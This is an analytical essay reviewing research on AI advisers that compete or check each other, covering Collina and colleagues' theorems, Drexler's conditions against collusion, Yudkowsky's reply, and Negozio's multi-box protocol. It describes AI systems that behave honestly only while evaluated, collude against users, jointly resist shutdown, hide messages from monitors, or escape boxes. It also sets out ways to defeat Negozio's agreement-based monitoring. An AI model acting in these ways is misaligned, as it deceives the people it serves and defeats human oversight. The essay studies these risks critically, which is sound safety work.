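Their main example is a doctor who consults AI advisers about which drug to prescribe. Each adviser wants patients to get better, but also wants to sell the drugs of the company that built or sponsors it. Suppose there are three drugs, X, Y and Z, each with its own maker and its own adviser. The right drug for a patient is worth 0.6 to the doctor, and either of the others is worth 0.4. Each adviser adds 0.3 to the value of its sponsor's drug. For a patient who needs X, the values are:

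| Drug | Doctor | Adviser X | Adviser Y | Adviser Z | Average of advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Advisers Y and Z would rather see their own drugs prescribed, and adviser X would push X on patients who need something else. None of them is aligned, but the average of their values is always the doctor's value plus 0.1, so it ranks the drugs as the doctor does.

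The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' utilities comes close to the user's:

|Σᵢ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε, for every action a and every state of the world y

Here u is the user's utility, Uᵢ is adviser i's utility, and the weights wᵢ are non-negative and add up to one. The constant c is −0.1 in the example, and ε is the largest remaining error. The set of all such weighted averages is the convex hull of the advisers' utilities, so the condition is that the user's utility lies in or near it.

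The condition can fail in ordinary situations. If the maker of Z has no adviser, the average of the other two advisers favours X and Y over Z by 0.15, and the smallest possible ε is 0.075. Some patients also need no drug, but nobody sells that option, so even with all three advisers the average favours prescribing something.

Biases might also cancel by chance. Suppose every developer aims for the user's utility and misses independently, with errors that average zero. Collina and colleagues show that an equal-weighted average of k models then meets the condition with probability at least 1 − δ if

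k > ln(2|A||Y|/δ) / 2ε²

where |A| and |Y| are the numbers of actions and states. For ten actions, 100 states and 95% confidence, about 530 models guarantee an ε of 0.1, and about 2,100 guarantee 0.05. The independence is doubtful, given how strongly errors correlate across today's models.

### Evaluating every model and picking one

The simplest version of the competition has three stages.

1. Each adviser commits to a fixed way of answering, as a company does when it releases a model.
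2. The user works out how well she would do on average with each adviser alone, and picks the best one.
3. She consults only that adviser and then acts. All the advisers care about what she does, including those she turned down.

Collina and colleagues study the Nash equilibria of this game, in which no adviser can do better by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. In every equilibrium, the user gets at least

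U* − 2ε

where U* is what she would get from a single, perfectly aligned adviser.

To see why, suppose the doctor's patients need X, Y and Z equally often, and she is using an adviser that recommends X to everyone. Her average payoff is 0.47, and so is adviser Y's. If Y started recommending the right drug every time, she would switch to Y. Her average would rise to 0.6, and Y's would rise to 0.7, because a third of patients need its drug. Y therefore has a reason to become honest, and recommending X to everyone can't be an equilibrium.

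The proof generalises this. Any adviser could adopt the behaviour of a perfectly aligned one, and the outcome would be the same whichever adviser did it. In equilibrium no adviser gains from doing so, so the weighted average of their utilities wouldn't rise either. Since that average matches the user's utility to within ε, the user would gain at most 2ε from having a perfectly aligned adviser.

How useful this is depends on ε. Without an adviser for Z, the doctor's guarantee falls to 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45, which is less than the 0.47 she would get by ignoring all the advisers and prescribing X to everyone.

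### Consulting all the models at once

In the other two main theorems, the user can talk to every adviser before she acts. One of them gives the same guarantee of U* − 2ε, but only if a perfectly aligned adviser could teach her the best action given everything that she and the advisers know. She would then act the same way whichever adviser had taught her. Without this assumption, the same honest answer might lead her to different decisions depending on which adviser gave it, because she combines it with what the others told her.

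The remaining theorem only needs an aligned adviser to give her a good estimate of each action's value. In return, she has to follow two rules. She reports her honest beliefs in every round of conversation, and she then chooses action a with a probability proportional to exp(λμₐ), where μₐ is her estimate of its value. This makes her behaviour change only slightly when her beliefs do. The theorem also assumes that her information and the advisers' are substitutes, which roughly means that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. Her guarantee is then

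OPT − 2ε − (estimation error) − log|A|/λ

where OPT is what she would get if she knew everything the advisers know. A larger λ shrinks the last term but makes estimation errors more costly. With utilities between 0 and 1 and three possible actions, the paper's formulas require a conversation of more than 10²⁴ rounds to keep the last two terms below 0.25 in total. Real conversations may go far better than this worst case, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

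Consulting several biased advisers isn't enough if they ignore each other, as Collina and colleagues show with a courtroom example. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 points when the judge convicts a guilty person, 1 when the judge convicts an innocent one and nothing for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 points when the judge acquits an innocent person, 1 when the judge acquits a guilty one and nothing for a conviction. The two lawyers' scores therefore always add up to the judge's.

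If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge convicts by default. The defence lawyer vouches for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. A defendant he vouches for is therefore equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which is just enough for the judge to acquit. The judge averages 1.67 points instead of 2. A prosecutor who knew what the defence was doing would identify the guilty, since this would double his average from 0.67 to 1.33.

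### Whether a good weighted average exists

Collina and colleagues tested the convex-hull condition on 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the user by scoring each action from 0 to 100 as an ordinary person with common sense would. The 100 advisers were the same model with reworded instructions. A second test used film ratings from MovieLens. The average human rating represented the user, and the advisers were again 100 variations of one prompt. In both tests, the researchers fitted the weights on four fifths of the items and measured the error on the rest.

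With all 100 advisers, the best weighted average had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single adviser's on ETHICS and 71% lower on MovieLens. Dropping the requirement that the weights add up to one raised the MovieLens reduction to 75%. These correspond to reductions of about 31% to 50% in root-mean-square error. The results were similar when the advisers started from six distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or an action-film fan.

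Collina and colleagues' third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers to American opinion surveys from people and from nine language models. They sampled 50 respondents for each group of topics. Non-negative combinations of the models consistently matched a person's answers better than the best single model did, and adding models generally improved the match.

So a good combination often exists, but finding one is much harder. The researchers fitted the weights to the user's own scores on hundreds of items, and a developer who had those scores could train a model on them directly. An equal-weighted average needs no scores, but on MovieLens it did worse than the best single adviser. According to the theorems, competition can work even if nobody knows the weights. However, checking whether the condition holds requires knowing a good deal about the user's utility.

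The experiments also measured average error, whereas ε is the largest error for any action in any state. The average error can be low even if every adviser favours a terrible action in a few cases.

### A simulated market

Collina and colleagues simulated competition in the game where the user picks one adviser. They used two invented tables of utilities and one based on MovieLens. In the MovieLens table, the user was the average viewer and the advisers were fans of six genres. The average viewer rated *Forrest Gump* highest among three romances, for example, while romance fans preferred *American Beauty*.

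Each adviser began with the recommendations that suited it best, and the user picked the adviser that was best for her. The others then took turns offering something that both they and the user preferred to her current choice, until none of them could. The researchers also searched for the equilibrium that was worst for the user.

The user never got less than U* − 2ε, and in some cases she got exactly that. Adding a second adviser to a market with only one usually improved her result significantly. For about a quarter of the adviser groups in the MovieLens game, turn-taking ended better for her than the worst equilibrium. These games had at most six advisers, and the computer was given everyone's utilities, so they test the mathematics more than whether real markets work this way.

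### Commitment, measurement and shared interests

Competition protects the user only if the advisers behave the same way in use as they did when she evaluated them. Fixed parameters don't guarantee this, because a released model that can recognise tests may give honest answers during the evaluation and biased ones afterwards. Collina and colleagues add that agents which remember past sessions and adapt may need a different theory, one that doesn't assume they commit to a strategy.

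The user also has to measure the outcome she really wants. If the doctor compares advisers by how satisfied her patients feel, the advisers will compete to satisfy patients, much as models trained for an audience's approval became more appealing without becoming more honest. If she wants to compare them by patients' health instead, the effects of a prescription might take years to measure.

Finally, biases that all the advisers share don't cancel out, and they can give the advisers a reason to collude. Suppose some patients are slightly better off without a drug. For them, prescribing nothing is worth 0.5 to the doctor and prescribing any of the three drugs is worth 0.45, but she can't tell who they are. Each adviser gets 0.5 if they are all honest about these patients, but 0.55 if they agree to recommend the three drugs in rotation.

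An adviser would still have an incentive to break the agreement by recommending its own drug for nearly all of these patients and no drug for the rest. The doctor would find this slightly better than the rotation and switch to that adviser, which would then get almost 0.75. Whether she receives honest advice depends on whether the advisers can keep their agreement.

When the convex-hull condition holds exactly, the advisers can't all gain by colluding, because honest advice already gives them the highest possible weighted average payoff. Among patients who need a drug, for instance, each adviser gets 0.7 from honesty and only 0.57 from rotation. Collusion therefore becomes attractive to the extent that the models share an interest the user doesn't have. Commercial chatbots might all gain from longer conversations, and more capable systems might all prefer not to be shut down.

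### Conditions that make collusion hard

Eric Drexler disputes the common assumption among people who worry about advanced AI that such systems would act together. His *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which adapts a section of his earlier report *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes dividing large tasks among many systems. Some compete to suggest plans and others look for flaws in them. People choose a plan, specialised agents carry out its steps, and further systems monitor the work. Whether these systems could collude to deceive people would depend on how their designers set them up.

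| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | A single refusal ruins it |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| Any system can talk to any other | Information flows through a few chosen channels |
| They meet repeatedly and see each other's actions | Each decision is a one-off that others barely see |
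| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack knowledge of the wider situation |

Drexler argues that designers would give up little by adopting what the right-hand column lists, because they have other reasons to want most of it. Several competing proposals give better answers than one, and critics are more useful if they have different aims. Using a fixed model that doesn't remember earlier problems also makes results more stable. But adding systems helps only if they differ, because copies of one critic will tend to miss the same deceptions.

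### Yudkowsky's reply

In an online discussion of Drexler's argument, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considered 20 systems far smarter than any human that would all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. He thought it hubris to expect people to stop them from cooperating. Each system, he argued, could model how the others think and cooperate with those likely to cooperate too. People couldn't join such a coalition because they can't model the systems well enough.

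Drexler didn't accept this as an argument against his proposal. He claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, and he thought that showing that none do would require something like a theorem.

Yudkowsky agreed that nobody was likely to produce a formal proof, and that some possible group of 20 superintelligences would include one that betrays the others. He said the harder question is which systems developers can get by using gradient descent to train networks they don't understand. Two AIs with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to betray each other, but he thought building them would take far more control over goals than this training gives.

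Another participant explained that merely having different goals may not be enough to stop AIs from colluding. Suppose two AIs each value controlling the world at 1 and every other outcome at 0, and people are about to shut both down. If the AIs overpower the people together and toss a coin for control, the expected value to each is 0.5, compared with 0 for being shut down. If their goals were exact opposites, so that one's victory was worth −1 to the other, the coin toss would be worth 0, the same as being shut down.

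Yudkowsky could believe that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but he asked how they would stop stronger ones that arrive six months later. Drexler replied that he would call such systems limited in scope rather than weak, and that they can excel at engineering design, strategic planning and simulated attacks. He said people could use them to build strong defences before a dangerous system exists. Their exchange left open whether those defences could be ready in time.

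Copies of the same model are a more immediate problem. One reader thought they would probably collude, and pointed out that language models share much of their knowledge because they train on much of the same text. Drexler replied that designers should often count copies as a single source of information. Designers can also restrict the copies' communication, deny them a shared clock so they can't time their actions together, and rerun them from saved states to see whether their answers change.

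I think Drexler is right that collusion isn't automatic, but his conditions are hard for developers to meet. The agents that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's evaluation coordinated despite their number, so large numbers alone are little protection. Another reader found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups but still expected two-player contests to end in collusion once the players became capable enough. This concern applies to safety methods in which two models debate in front of a human judge.

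### Isolated superintelligences that judge each other

Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, takes restricted communication to its limit. He compares the idea to questioning students separately after they claim that a flat tyre made them miss an exam. If they are asked which tyre it was, honest students will agree and liars probably won't. The protocol works like this:

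1. Each superintelligence runs in its own box and can't communicate with people or directly with the others.
2. It can submit items to a shared record, such as a proof that it is aligned, a request to modify itself, or a report of a hidden message in another's submission.
3. The others judge each item without seeing one another's judgements.
4. A program finds the largest group whose members usually agree and treats their majority view as correct.
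5. Members gain reputation for correct judgements and lose it for incorrect ones. The program deletes any member that the group finds guilty of hiding messages.
6. A superintelligence with a high reputation leaves its box once several others with high reputations have accepted its alignment proof.

Negozio proves that the largest group will almost certainly consist of the honest members. Suppose honest members make random mistakes at rates e₁ and e₂. Two of them agree with probability

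1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁e₂

which is 82% if both rates are 10%. The proof assumes that any pair with a dishonest member agrees only 50% of the time. With ten superintelligences, about 200 judged items would then be enough to identify the honest ones with 99% confidence.

The argument depends almost entirely on that 50% assumption, which is hard to believe. Suppose six of the ten accept every proof and request, hoping that the others will do the same for them. They agree 100% of the time without communicating. Since they are the largest group, the program treats their view as correct, and the four honest members lose reputation. The protocol even encourages this by giving a large bonus for accepting a proof that leads to a release.

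A dishonest member could also answer honestly on almost every item and lie only on the proofs that most affect its goals. If it lies on 5% of items and otherwise makes the usual mistakes, it agrees with an honest member about 79% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the 82% agreement between two honest members.

Negozio argues that diverse superintelligences can converge only on the truth, because there are endless possible lies. But they could also converge on accepting everything, a simple rule that any of them could think of. He also relies on a conjecture that agents' opinions converge on the truth as they become more intelligent. Even if that is right, a superintelligence can know the truth and report something else.

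Hidden messages are another weak point. Negozio reasons that a message that goes undetected has not been received, but the intended reader could notice a message that everyone else misses. Research from 2024 that he cites found that AI agents could collude secretly by hiding messages in innocent-looking text, even when their communication was restricted.

The protocol also has demanding prerequisites. Developers would need to know how to build superintelligences that differ greatly and how to contain them physically, and Negozio leaves both problems to others. Developers would also have to deny each superintelligence unrestricted access to a large memory at the start, because it might use the space to simulate the others and predict their judgements. Negozio also acknowledges that more boxes mean more chances of an escape. If each of 20 boxes independently had a 1% chance of failing, the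 chance of at least one escape would be 18%.

### Diverse models that influence each other

Drexler and Negozio both want to limit communication, but Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), from King's College London and other institutions, want AI systems to argue with and influence each other. Their paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, starts from Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. They argue that the behaviour of a sufficiently general AI is similarly undecidable, so nobody can guarantee its alignment. They therefore propose an ecosystem of agents with different goals and ways of reasoning, in which no single agent dominates and agents can counter any that become harmful.

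Turing's result is weaker support for this than it may seem. It rules out a method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones designed to make proofs easy. If undecidability rules out guarantees for a single AI, it also rules them out for an ecosystem of agents, since one program can run the whole ecosystem.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran ten ethical debates in each of two settings and analysed 1,029 comments. In one setting, a human expert challenged commercial models with provocative arguments. In the other, two small open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, took the provocateur's role in debates with other open models. The researchers tracked changes in the comments' meaning, emotional tone and complexity, and counted a large combined change as a shift of opinion.

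The commercial models rarely shifted and kept to a narrow range of ideas. The open models shifted often, mostly in response to the provocateurs, and their comments covered more than 12 clusters of meaning. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) concludes that the open models formed a more resilient ecosystem and that the commercial models' rigidity made them harder to correct if they were already off course.

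The experiment doesn't establish either conclusion. The two settings differed in both the models and the provocateurs, so a human's arguments may have worked less well than a model's. The researchers also measured how much opinions varied, not how much harm they would do. A model that is easily persuaded to drop a bad position can probably be persuaded to adopt one easily too. In the open debates, the provocateurs led other models to accept or tolerate subversive arguments. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that this openness carries a risk of misalignment without some control.

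Mutual influence may also remove the differences that the proposal depends on. If one persuasive agent can win over most of the others, a group that started with many opinions could end up with one. A more informative experiment would start with most agents sharing a harmful goal and measure how often a well-behaved minority changes the majority's behaviour. It would then compare that rate with how often a harmful minority corrupts a well-behaved group.
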